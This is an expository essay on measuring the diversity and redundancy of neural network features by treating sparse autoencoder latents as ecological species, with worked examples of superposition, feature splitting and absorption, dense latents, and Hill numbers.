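# Measuring the diversity and redundancy of neural network features with ecological indices

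## Features, species and the idea of counting both

Ecologists describe a forest or a reef partly by its diversity, meaning how many species live there, how evenly the individuals are divided among them, and how much the species differ. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have a similar counting problem. A trained network represents many properties of its input, known as features, and current tools find tens of thousands of candidate features in a single layer. Treating features as species would let researchers apply ecological statistics to them.

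The idea is new, and Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) come closest to it in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They count the features in a layer with an index that they connect to the Hill numbers, which ecologists use to express diversity as a number of equally common species. No published study seems to apply the full ecological procedure to features, including an estimate of what the survey missed, and then compare the result with how well people can monitor the network.

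### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. In a language model, each layer produces one such list, or activation vector, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). The length of the list is the layer's dimension. The dimension is 4,096 in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the language model used in the experiments in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026).

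It would be convenient if each entry in the list, each neuron, tracked one recognisable property, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. Some neurons do behave like this, but many respond to several unrelated things, especially in large language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore think of a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions across all the neurons at once. The familiar example comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. If feature i has the direction wᵢ, and on some input it has the value fᵢ (zero when the property is absent), then the activation vector is a plain sum:

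h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number it can hold that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that networks use this extra room. They use the term superposition for a layer representing more features than it has dimensions, so that the feature directions have to overlap. This overlap causes interference, the unwanted signal that one feature adds when another is read out.

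Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give an example small enough to work by hand. Put three features into two dimensions, with directions 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying the activation vector by a feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products gives that feature's readout. If only feature 1 is active, with value 2, the activation vector is (2, 0) and the three readouts are 2, −1 and −1. The two −1s are interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them and leaves the correct values of 2, 0 and 0. If feature 2 is also active, with value 1, the vector becomes (1.5, 0.87) and the readouts after the ReLU are 1.5, 0 and 0. Feature 1 appears weaker than it is, and feature 2 appears inactive. If all three features are active at equal strength, their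 directions cancel, and the vector is the same as for an input with no active features.

So the arrangement helps only when few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues observed this in a toy network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks.

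### From activations to latents

In the toy network the directions are there to look at. In a real one nobody knows them, and researchers have to estimate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. The plain version, which Bereska and colleagues use, works in two steps:

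1. Encode: z = ReLU(Wx + b). This turns the activation vector x into one number per latent, and most of those numbers are zero.
2. Decode: x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the dictionary direction of latent i.

Training adjusts the weights to minimize ‖x − x′‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …) over a large set of activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes total activation, so a latent stays at zero unless activating it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

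The three directions from earlier show why the penalty matters. The vector (1.5, 0.87) came from feature values (2, 1, 0), but the values (3, 2, 1) reconstruct it just as well, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. The penalty favours (2, 1, 0) because its values sum to 3 instead of 6. A plain SAE can still get this vector wrong. Its encoder is one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, and if it uses the dictionary directions themselves with no bias, it returns (1.5, 0, 0), so only one latent is active although two features were present. Counting active latents can therefore miss features even when the dictionary is perfect.

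Real dictionaries are much larger. The SAEs in *Beyond Token Scale* have 65,536 latents, sixteen for each of the layer's dimensions, with a limit of 128 active at a time. They keep only the largest activations instead of using the penalty. Gemma Scope 2 is an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that most users choose the versions with about 262,000 latents, of which roughly 30 to 60 are active at once. A latent is still an estimate of a feature. An SAE can split one feature into several latents, for instance, and researchers have no agreed definition of a single feature to check a latent against.

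### Species, individuals and abundance

In ecology, an individual is one organism, a species is a kind of organism, and the abundance of a species is how much of it there is, often given as its share of all the individuals. *Is a community still a community?* (Stroud, Bush and colleagues, 2015) recommends defining a community as a group of interacting species populations living in the same place. This definition is not fully settled. When Stroud and colleagues asked 100 ecologists and students of ecology to define a community, only about half of the answers mentioned interaction. They also point out that the boundaries of a study community are usually artificial and chosen by the researcher.

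In one survey, *Consistent patterns of common species across tropical tree communities*, Cooper, Lewis and colleagues (2024) pooled data from 1,568 plots of old-growth forest in Africa, Amazonia and Southeast Asia. The plots held just over a million trees with trunks at least 10 cm across, and botanists had identified the species of 93.3% of them. Cooper and colleagues estimate that on each continent a little over 2% of the species account for half of all the trees.

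Two invented forests, each with 1,000 trees and ten species, show how this kind of unevenness affects a count. In the even forest, every species has 100 trees. In the dominated forest, one species has 910 trees and the other nine have 10 each. A species list would not distinguish the two forests, but somebody who identifies twenty trees at random can expect to find about nine species in the even forest and two or three in the dominated one.

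SAE latents resemble the dominated forest more than the even one. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that latents' firing frequencies roughly follow a power law, with some latents firing far more often than the rest. The rarest latents fire even less often than a power law predicts.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared how fields from ecology to energy policy use the word "diversity" and found the same three components in all of them. Variety is the number of types, which ecologists call richness. Balance is how the total is divided among the types, which they call evenness. Disparity is how different the types are from one another. The two forests have equal variety but very different balance, and their disparity can't be determined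 from the tree counts.

Variety, balance and disparity are each insufficient alone. Stirling argues that twenty kinds of beetle make a less diverse community than a somewhat smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Conversely, an electricity supply that takes 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar ones. Stirling also points out, importantly for networks, that variety and balance depend on a judgement about disparity, because somebody has to decide where one category stops and the next begins.

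In a neural network, variety concerns how many distinct features a layer represents, and in particular whether it represents more features than it has dimensions. Balance concerns whether the layer's activity on ordinary inputs is concentrated in a few features or spread over many. Disparity concerns how different the features are. A hundred latents might represent a hundred unrelated properties or a hundred slight variations on "this is computer code". Low disparity is one kind of redundancy, called statistical redundancy, in which features overlap in direction or fire on the same inputs. Functional redundancy means that the remaining features could take over the function of a deleted one, which measuring overlap cannot establish.

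Disparity is also the component that is least obvious how to measure. Two latents might be similar in direction, in the tokens they fire on, or in their effect on the model's output. This difficulty also arises outside neural networks. As van Dam (2019) points out in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, researchers can infer similarities from the same data in many ways, so any index built on pairwise similarity depends on an ad hoc choice.

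### What plays the part of a species

Stirling's framework requires only that a system's elements can be sorted into categories, so it is easy to apply in different fields. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as the discovery of species, because a tester who has run a program on random inputs for a week without finding a vulnerability still wants to know how much remains undiscovered. In *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) applied Stirling's components to research on language technology. They found about 80 diversity measures under more than 100 names, and almost none measured balance alone.

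For trees, the elements and categories are mostly given in advance. For network features a researcher has to pick them, and a workable set of correspondences looks like this:

| In a forest | In a network | The choice to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Species | One latent of an SAE, standing in for a feature | A different SAE on the same layer may draw the lines between features elsewhere |
| Individual | One firing of a latent on one token | How strong an activation has to be to count, and why a token is the right unit |
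| Abundance | A latent's share of firings, of total activation or of causal effect | The three shares can rank the same latents differently |
| Survey plot | One document, or one token | Neighbouring tokens are related, so they are not independent samples |
| Community | All the latents that fire in one layer on a stated body of text | Another layer or another body of text gives another community |

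Ecologists also have to justify how they divide organisms into species. Botanists long considered *Protium heptaphyllum* one of the dominant trees of the Amazon, but *Revisiting the hyperdominance of Neotropical tree species* presents evidence that it is several lineages, some of which may be rare or threatened. Splitting a species this way raises variety and changes balance. An SAE that splits one common feature into six latents would have the same effects on measured feature diversity.

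The analogy is weakest at the level of the individual. Unlike trees, which can be counted in whole numbers, activations vary by degree, so a researcher who counts firings needs a cut-off, much as Cooper and colleagues needed their 10 cm cut-off. Bereska and colleagues avoid this by not counting individuals and instead defining a latent's abundance as its share of all the activation in the sample.

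A tree belongs to one species, but a single token can activate 128 latents. A token therefore looks more like a very small plot where no species appears twice than like an individual. Ecologists use the term "incidence data" for records of only presence or absence in each plot, as opposed to counts. *Inventory statistics meet big data* notes that counts can always be converted to incidence data but that the reverse is generally impossible, so a researcher who may later want counts per document should keep them from the start. *Beyond Token Scale* adds another option, since some of its SAEs produce one set of active latents for a whole chunk of text.

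The way researchers define their sampling units can change the result of a field study. *Definition of sampling units begets conclusions in ecology* compares the same two reindeer districts using two kinds of unit. When the researchers chose units by eye, silica-rich grasses were about equally scarce in both districts. When they used units that followed formal rules, the grasses were considerably more abundant in the eastern district.

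The analogy in the community row is also imperfect. Features in a layer affect one another through interference and because later layers combine them, but they have no births, deaths or competition for light. Features can be counted without these processes, but ecological explanations of *why* diversity matters often depend on them.

### Two hopes

Counting features is of practical interest because of two predictions. One concerns robustness, a network's ability to keep performing under a specified disturbance. Ecologists have long expected diverse communities to be more stable than less diverse ones, although Estève and colleagues note that counterexamples exist. By analogy, a layer with many features, or with features that can stand in for each other, might hold up better when some of its units are removed, when the data change, or when an attacker slightly alters an input to cause a mistake.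 For such attacks, however, Bereska and colleagues describe an existing hypothesis to the contrary. Interference between overlapping features may give the attacker something to exploit, in which case packing more features into a layer would make the network easier to fool.

The other hope is that the diversity of a network's whole set of features helps predict its monitorability, meaning how reliably an observer can detect a stated property of the model's behaviour from its activations or from the reasoning it writes out. This goes further than Shi and colleagues, who describe particular settings in which features recovered from a network already help with detection. If the features are distinct and the catalogue is nearly complete, a monitor that reads them should seldom encounter one that isn't in the catalogue. But diversity could also make detection harder, because a layer with a great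 many features, most of them rare, gives a monitor more to miss.

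## What counts as one feature, and how much of it there is

Testing either prediction requires a list of features and an amount for each one, because every diversity index is calculated from such a list. In the table of correspondences above, the species are SAE latents. Neurons, principal components or clusters of similar latents could be used instead, and these choices can give very different counts for the same layer.

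### Neurons and principal components

Neurons are the easiest units to list because the network's designers fixed their number, but a neuron's activity depends on how the features line up with the axes. For example, a layer might have two neurons and two features, with feature 1 active on 100 tokens and feature 2 on 10 others, always with value 1. If each feature has its own neuron, the neurons' shares of total activation are 91% and 9%. Rotating both feature directions by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), gives each neuron an activation of 0.71 or −0.71 on all 110 tokens. By absolute size, the shares are then an even 50% and 50%, although feature 1 is still ten times as common as feature 2 and the two directions are still at right angles.

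Real language models allow this kind of rotation. In a transformer, the standard architecture, every layer reads from and adds to a shared vector called the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) describes how rotating this vector, along with all the weight matrices that read from it or write to it, leaves the model's computation exactly the same. The coordinates of the residual stream are therefore arbitrary in principle, but some axes become special during training, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes to the widely used optimizer Adam.

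Neurons are more plausible as features in other parts of a network. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) finds meaningful axes in the parts of a transformer layer that compute new values, though not in the residual stream. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that randomly rotating the activations of image classifiers did damage that retraining could not repair. But neurons did not match between independently trained networks, which makes lists of neurons hard to compare.

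Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most, each at right angles to the others. They rotate with the data, so rotation is not a problem. But a layer can't have more components than dimensions, so they can't reveal superposition. In the earlier example of three directions at 120°, if the features are independent and equally common, the activations vary equally in every direction of the plane, so no pair of axes stands out.

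A component's size is also a poor guide to its importance. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied the largest component before layer 10 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. At every token position except the first, they replaced its value with one from another text. Doing the same to any of the other 29 leading components changed the model's output more.

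### Feature splitting

An SAE can list more features than the layer has dimensions, so its latents are the natural features to count. However, the list depends on the dictionary's size. A feature with one latent in a small dictionary often has several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens starting with a capital "L" and another for those starting with a lowercase "l". An SAE that Braun and colleagues trained had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "posted by".

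To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on a few latents to recognise tokens starting with a given letter, then add one more latent. If the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, rises by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of a split. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses this test. Such splits are a problem when counting latents, although Chanin and colleagues don't consider them necessarily a problem for interpretation.

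An artificial example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a dictionary has five latents, each firing 1,000 times at the same strength on some body of text. Ten latents then replace one of them, all with its direction and each firing on a different tenth of the original's 1,000 tokens. The network, the reconstruction of every activation vector and the penalty on total activation are unchanged, but richness rises from 5 to 14. The chance that two randomly chosen firings come from the same latent changes much less, from 20% to about 16%, because it depends mostly on the common latents.

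Some splits may pick out finer features that the network really uses, but others may not correspond to anything it uses. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on synthetic data with two features in 100 dimensions, in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. An SAE can also split a single curved feature, such as one whose values lie around a circle. According to *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), it can slightly reduce its loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc. This raises the count of latents even though the circle is still one feature.

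### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, which leaves latents that are easy to recognise. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most such tokens but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" fires there instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Setting this second latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

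This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles, each of length 1, and that both have value 1 on the word "short". Two separate latents add 2 to the penalty. A single latent whose direction is the sum of the two gives the same reconstruction and adds only 1, if the general "starts with S" latent stays at zero. If every dictionary direction must have length 1, the single latent needs a value of 1.41, which still adds less than 2.

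Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four synthetic features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then changed the data so that one feature, present on 5% of inputs, occurred only when a more common feature, present on 25%, was also present. The common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, lowering its frequency from 25% to 20%. A dictionary can therefore have the right number of latents and still give the wrong abundances.

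Species lists avoid absorption by keeping to one rank. A botanist would not list "palm" and "coconut palm" as two species, with "palm" covering every palm except coconut palms. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. But they tested only features for the first letters of words, and Shi and colleagues point out that the rates, which average up to about 35%, depend on thresholds set by hand.

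### Whether latents are basic units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary size is likely to give the correct list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit is made of smaller ones).

They tested completeness by training eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the SAE now represents the same information twice. They found both kinds. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". A larger dictionary therefore adds new information as well as splitting existing latents.

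To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the dictionary directions of another SAE. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. They illustrate the likely cause with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of them active on each input. A larger one can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", with only one active on each input. This lowers the sparsity penalty and raises richness from six to nine, although there are no new colours or shapes.

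This evidence against atomicity is weaker than the evidence against completeness. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and Shi and colleagues note that it was not tested on activations or by intervening in the network. Even so, the number of latents in a dictionary clearly can't be used as the number of features in a layer. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Even at a fixed size, SAEs trained from different random starting points learn partly different latents.

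### Cut-offs for latents and for microbes

One remedy is to merge similar latents and count the clusters. This would undo the ten-way split above, since all ten latents have the same direction. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

Leask and colleagues matched latents between their GPT-2 SAEs with a cosine cut-off of 0.7. This figure had some basis, since latents below it tended to improve the reconstruction when added to the smaller SAE, and latents above it tended to make it worse. They used 0.4 for SAEs from Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2.

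A small change in the cut-off can change the number of clusters, as happens with latents for combined features. Suppose the latents for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and the latent for "blue square" lies halfway between them, so its cosine with each is 0.71. Linking all pairs with a cosine above 0.7 puts the three latents in one cluster, even though the cosine between "blue" and "square" is 0. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 puts each latent in its own cluster.

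Microbiologists have long faced the same difficulty. Reference databases lack most microbes, so researchers sequence a marker gene, usually the 16S rRNA gene, and group similar sequences into "operational taxonomic units" that stand in for species. The traditional cut-off is 97% identity, which *Optimizing the quality of clinical studies on oral microbiome* traces to the 1990s. *Broadscale Ecological Patterns Are Robust to Use of Exact Sequence Variants* explains it as a compromise that took account of earlier standards for defining species and the false diversity that sequencing errors create. *Expanding the UniFrac Toolbox* calls the choice arbitrary because the gene varies along a continuum instead of forming neat clusters.

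Stricter cut-offs don't solve the problem. *Data-Driven Modeling for Species-Level Taxonomic Assignment From 16S rRNA* grouped full-length sequences at 99% identity. With one reference database, 0.29% of the units contained more than one species, and with another, about 19% did. But broad comparisons can still hold when the unit changes, according to the title of *Broadscale Ecological Patterns*. Bereska and colleagues hope for something similar with SAEs. Absolute counts change with the settings, but they consider comparisons between networks valid when the settings are identical.

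Because organisms have ancestors, biologists can also check their groupings against evolutionary history, which does not depend on the cut-off. *CORE*, a database of mouth bacteria, combined sequence similarity with evolutionary trees and existing names, and chose 98% because it agreed best with established species. *Species-level microbiota of ticks and fleas from Marmota himalayana* first grouped sequences at 98.7%, then regrouped the results by their position on a tree. The check is imperfect because the tree comes largely from the same gene used to measure similarity, and *CORE* relied on genetic distance when its criteria conflicted.

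Latents have no such family tree, because each SAE is fitted separately. A large SAE's latents do not descend from a small SAE's, although the word "splitting" suggests they do. In this respect the network case is worse than the ecological one, because no history could settle whether two latents with a cosine of 0.7 are one feature.

Researchers can delete a latent and rerun the network on the same text, whereas ecologists cannot remove a species and rerun the same forest. If ten latents had the same effect on everything downstream, that would be a good reason to count them as one. This check is not yet common practice. Shi and colleagues describe a case in GPT-2 small where a single yes-or-no property was spread over at least ten latents, and they found no study establishing that those latents have distinct roles.

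Cosine similarity also ignores when latents fire, because it compares only the directions they write. This may not matter much within one model. For pairs of latents in two of the GPT-2 SAEs with a cosine above 0.5, Leask and colleagues found that cosine explained 87% of the variation in how similarly the latents activated. But it matters a great deal when comparing separately trained models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that the residual streams of such models differ by what looks like a random rotation, so latents that do the same thing can have unrelated directions until the rotation is corrected.

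### Three meanings of abundance

After listing the latents, a researcher still has to decide how to measure the amount of each. Three invented latents show how much the result can depend on the definition. The effect of a firing is the change in the model's output, in arbitrary units, when the latent is set to zero.

| Latent | Firings | Strength | Effect per firing | Share of firings | Share of activation | Share of effect |
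|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 900 | 1 | 0.01 | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| Computer code | 90 | 20 | 0.2 | 9% | 60% | 20% |
| Refusing a request | 10 | 30 | 6.3 | 1% | 10% | 70% |

Each definition ranks a different latent first. Firing frequency is the closest to counting individuals, but it counts a latent the same whether it is barely or strongly active.

A latent's share of total activation takes into account how strongly it fires. Bereska and colleagues justify this measure by the sparsity penalty, which ties a latent's activation to how much it improves the reconstruction. They prefer activations to the SAE's weights because a dictionary can contain latents that never fire. Their measure requires the latents to be on a common scale, because doubling the length of a latent's dictionary direction and halving its activation reduces its share without changing the reconstruction.

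A more serious objection is that a latent can improve the reconstruction while hardly affecting the output. Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE for GPT-2 small had a group of 593 latents related to the nearly inert principal component. The corresponding group had only two latents in an SAE they trained to preserve the model's output and the activations of later layers. In a comparison at layer 6, where the two types of SAE preserved the model's performance about equally well, the ordinary one used about 26,000 latents and the other about 15,000. Much of an ordinary dictionary's richness may therefore come from latents that describe variation with little effect on what the model does.

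Causal effect is closest to what most researchers want to know, but it has problems as a measure of abundance. It depends on the output chosen, so the "short" latent matters a lot for spelling but might matter little for anything else. The effects of individual latents also may not add up to a meaningful total. If two latents do the same job, deleting either one may change nothing, and a feature with a good backup would appear to be absent. This is a serious flaw for a study of redundancy, unless the researcher also deletes latents in groups.

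### Latents that are active much of the time

The choice of definition matters most for "dense" latents, which fire on a large share of all tokens. If 50 latents are active on each token, one that fires on half the tokens accounts for 1% of all firings, compared with 0.006% for the average latent in a dictionary of 16,384. SAEs are supposed to find sparse features, so some researchers have suspected that dense latents are artefacts and have tried to eliminate them through training. If they are right, the most abundant "species" in the layer are not real features.

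Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE training alone produces dense latents, which they defined as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, they removed the directions these latents span from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared again. If the training procedure alone produced dense latents, they should have appeared in both cases, so their source is in the network's activations.

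Sun and colleagues found that many dense latents come in pairs with almost exactly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Counting latents therefore gives two where there is arguably one feature. Clustering by cosine similarity doesn't merge the pair, because their similarity is close to −1, the lowest possible value.

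Some dense latents also seem to change their meaning from one text to another. In one document, a pair tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer; in another, it tracked healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one side of such a pair while the model was generating text, then had a second language model judge which side's examples the output resembled. For the eleven best-scoring pairs, the verdict was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. An ecological survey needs each species to keep its identity from plot to plot, but shifts in meaning between texts may be common among the most active latents.

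Other dense latents have clearer functions. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and some promote next tokens that start with a particular letter. Another group has little direct effect on which token the model predicts, but some of them affect how confident the prediction is. Their causal abundance therefore depends on whether a researcher measures changes in the predicted token or in the model's confidence.

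Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features. Excluding all dense latents from a diversity index would discard real structure, but including them all may count some features twice and let in some mixtures. Calculating the index both ways would at least show how much the result depends on the dense latents.

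## Richness and evenness as one family of numbers

Many indices reduce a list of latents and their shares to a single number. Richness counts the latents present and ignores their shares, while other indices give more weight to the common ones. In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill brought several of the best-known indices into one family, whose members differ only in how much weight they give to rare species.

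### Hill numbers

If species i has a share pᵢ of the total abundance, the Hill number of order q is

D(q) = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1−q))

The formula looks odd, but Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, explains it as an average. Call 1/pᵢ the rarity of a species, so that a share of 0.1 means a rarity of 10 and a share of 0.7 means a rarity of 1.43. Every Hill number is a mean rarity, with each species weighted by its share, and q sets the kind of mean. For four species with shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1:

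- q = 0 gives the ordinary arithmetic mean, 0.7 × 1.43 + 3 × 0.1 × 10 = 4. Each species contributes pᵢ × 1/pᵢ = 1, so the result is always the richness.
- q = 1 gives the geometric mean, 1.43^0.7 × 10^0.3 ≈ 2.56.
- q = 2 gives the harmonic mean, 1/(0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1/0.52 ≈ 1.92.

At q = 1 the formula itself breaks down, because the exponent divides by zero, so the value has to come from a limit. The logarithm of D(q) is ln(p₁^q + p₂^q + …) divided by 1 − q. As q approaches 1, both parts approach zero, and the ratio of their derivatives gives

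H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

This is the Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about the species of a randomly chosen individual. Here it is about 0.94, and e^0.94 is 2.56.

When q = 2, the sum is the probability, 0.52, that two individuals drawn at random with replacement belong to the same species. The Simpson index is the probability that they differ, 0.48. The Hill number of order 2 is the average number of pairs needed to get a match.

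Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four language models and used the order-2 formula to measure how many of the models use each latent. If the models select a latent on 700, 100, 100 and 100 tokens, the formula gives 1.92 models. If they all select it equally often, it gives 4. Most latents in the dictionary scored close to 4.

When all species have equal shares, the Hill number of every order equals the number of species. This is why ecologists call Hill numbers "effective numbers of species". A value of 1.92 at order 2 means the community is as diverse as one with 1.92 equally common species.

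### The replication principle

Suppose two islands have the same number of animals and the same diversity, but no species in common. Together, they should have twice the diversity of either island. More generally, pooling n such islands should multiply the diversity by n. Ecologists call this requirement the replication principle.

Hill numbers double when we pool two equally large communities that have the same shares but no species in common. Pooling halves every share and doubles the number of terms, so the sum inside the formula is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)^q = 2^(1−q). Raising this factor to the outer exponent, 1/(1−q), gives exactly 2. For example, if two such islands each have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, together they have 8, 5.12 and 3.85 effective species at q = 0, 1 and 2.

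In this example the Shannon entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.63 and the Simpson index from 0.48 to 0.74, so neither doubles. With thousands of species, they fall much further short of doubling. If a layer has 10,000 equally used latents and loses half of them, its Simpson index falls from 0.9999 to 0.9998. A researcher who reported this as a drop of about 0.01% would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

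### Choosing an order

The order matters a great deal when the shares are uneven, as examples from earlier sections show:

| Community | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| Three equally common species | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The even forest | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The dominated forest | 10 | 1.65 | 1.21 |
| Five equally used latents | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The same five, after one splits into ten | 14 | 7.9 | 6.1 |

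In the first two rows, the community with four species is more diverse at order 0, but the community with three is more diverse at orders 1 and 2. Neither ranking is wrong, because they reflect different views about how much a rare species should matter. The last row shows that a higher order reduces the distortion from feature splitting but doesn't remove it.

Reversals like this are common in real data. In published figures for marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, Leinster found that for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites, which site is more diverse depends on the order q. Researchers can therefore pick, deliberately or not, the order that suits their conclusion. Leinster recommends plotting D(q) against q for all orders from zero up, which gives a graph called a diversity profile. There are 8 species of great ape, but 99.99% of great apes are human, so their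 profile starts at 8 and drops almost immediately to 1.

Some ecologists treat Hill numbers as the correct measures of diversity in general. Lou Jost named them "true diversities", and Leinster proves that no other measures based on abundance have a certain set of natural properties. Ricotta and Feoli (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere*, disagree and object to the replication principle. In an even community, each additional species raises a Hill number of any order by exactly 1. They accept this for conservation, where a hundred equally common species should count for twice as much as fifty. But they argue that many ecological processes, including stability and the response to disturbance, are not linear, and that a sixth species may matter much more than a 501st. Shannon entropy behaves this way, rising by 0.18 when an even community goes from 5 species to 6 and by 0.002 when it goes from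 500 to 501.

I think this objection carries over to networks, since robustness is a response to disturbance.

If extra features help a network by backing one another up, the first backup probably helps more than the hundredth. Still, choosing between Shannon entropy and the Hill number of order 1 makes little practical difference, because the Hill number is the exponential of the entropy and networks therefore rank in the same order on both. The choice affects linear fits and phrases such as "twice as diverse", but not rank correlations.

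### Effective features

Bereska and colleagues' count of features, which they call effective features or F, is the Hill number of order 1 applied to SAE latents. Bereska and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Run the network on a sample of inputs and record a layer's activation vectors.
2. Encode each vector with an SAE trained on that layer.
3. Add up each latent's activation over the whole sample and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share pᵢ.
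4. Calculate the entropy H of the shares, and take F = e^H.

They then divide F by the number of neurons, N, to get a measure of superposition, ψ = F/N. A value of 2 is supposed to mean that the layer simulates two "virtual neurons" for every real one.

The three invented latents from the previous section had 30%, 60% and 10% of the total activation, so F is about 2.5. Their shares of firings (90%, 9% and 1%) would give an F of 1.4, so the definition of abundance can matter as much as the order.

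Bereska and colleagues choose order 1 because, they argue, only Shannon entropy has the properties a feature count needs. One of these is additivity, which means that the entropies of two independent sets of features should add up. But as Leinster explains, the logarithm of every Hill number is additive in this sense, and Alfréd Rényi introduced this family of entropies in 1961 partly to show this. Singling out Shannon entropy requires a stronger condition on how total entropy divides into entropy between groups and entropy within them. Order 1 is a reasonable compromise between rare and common latents, but other orders are also defensible.

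Another property on their list is that adding a feature always raises the count. This holds if all shares are equal, but not in general. Ten equally used latents give F = 10. If an eleventh latent is added and accounts for 90% of the total activation, F falls to 1.7, even though the first ten are as active as before. The dense latents described in the previous section could have this effect on a smaller scale.

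### Tests on small networks

Bereska and colleagues first tested F on toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, where the true features are known. They trained 100 networks to pass 20 features through 5 neurons, with the probability that a feature was absent ranging from 0.1% to 99.9%. For each network they collected 10,000 activation vectors, trained an SAE with 40 latents and calculated superposition from the SAE's activations alone. The results correlated at r = 0.94 with reference values taken from the networks' weights. An alternative measure, based on the sum of the squared weights, worked equally well on the true weights but failed on the SAE's weights, giving values of 0.1 to 0.7 where 1 to 4 was expected.

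This is good evidence that an SAE can recover differences in superposition between small networks. It is weaker evidence about the size of F, because a measure that was always twice the true value would have the same correlation. The features were also independent of one another. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied superposition with sparse, uncorrelated features.

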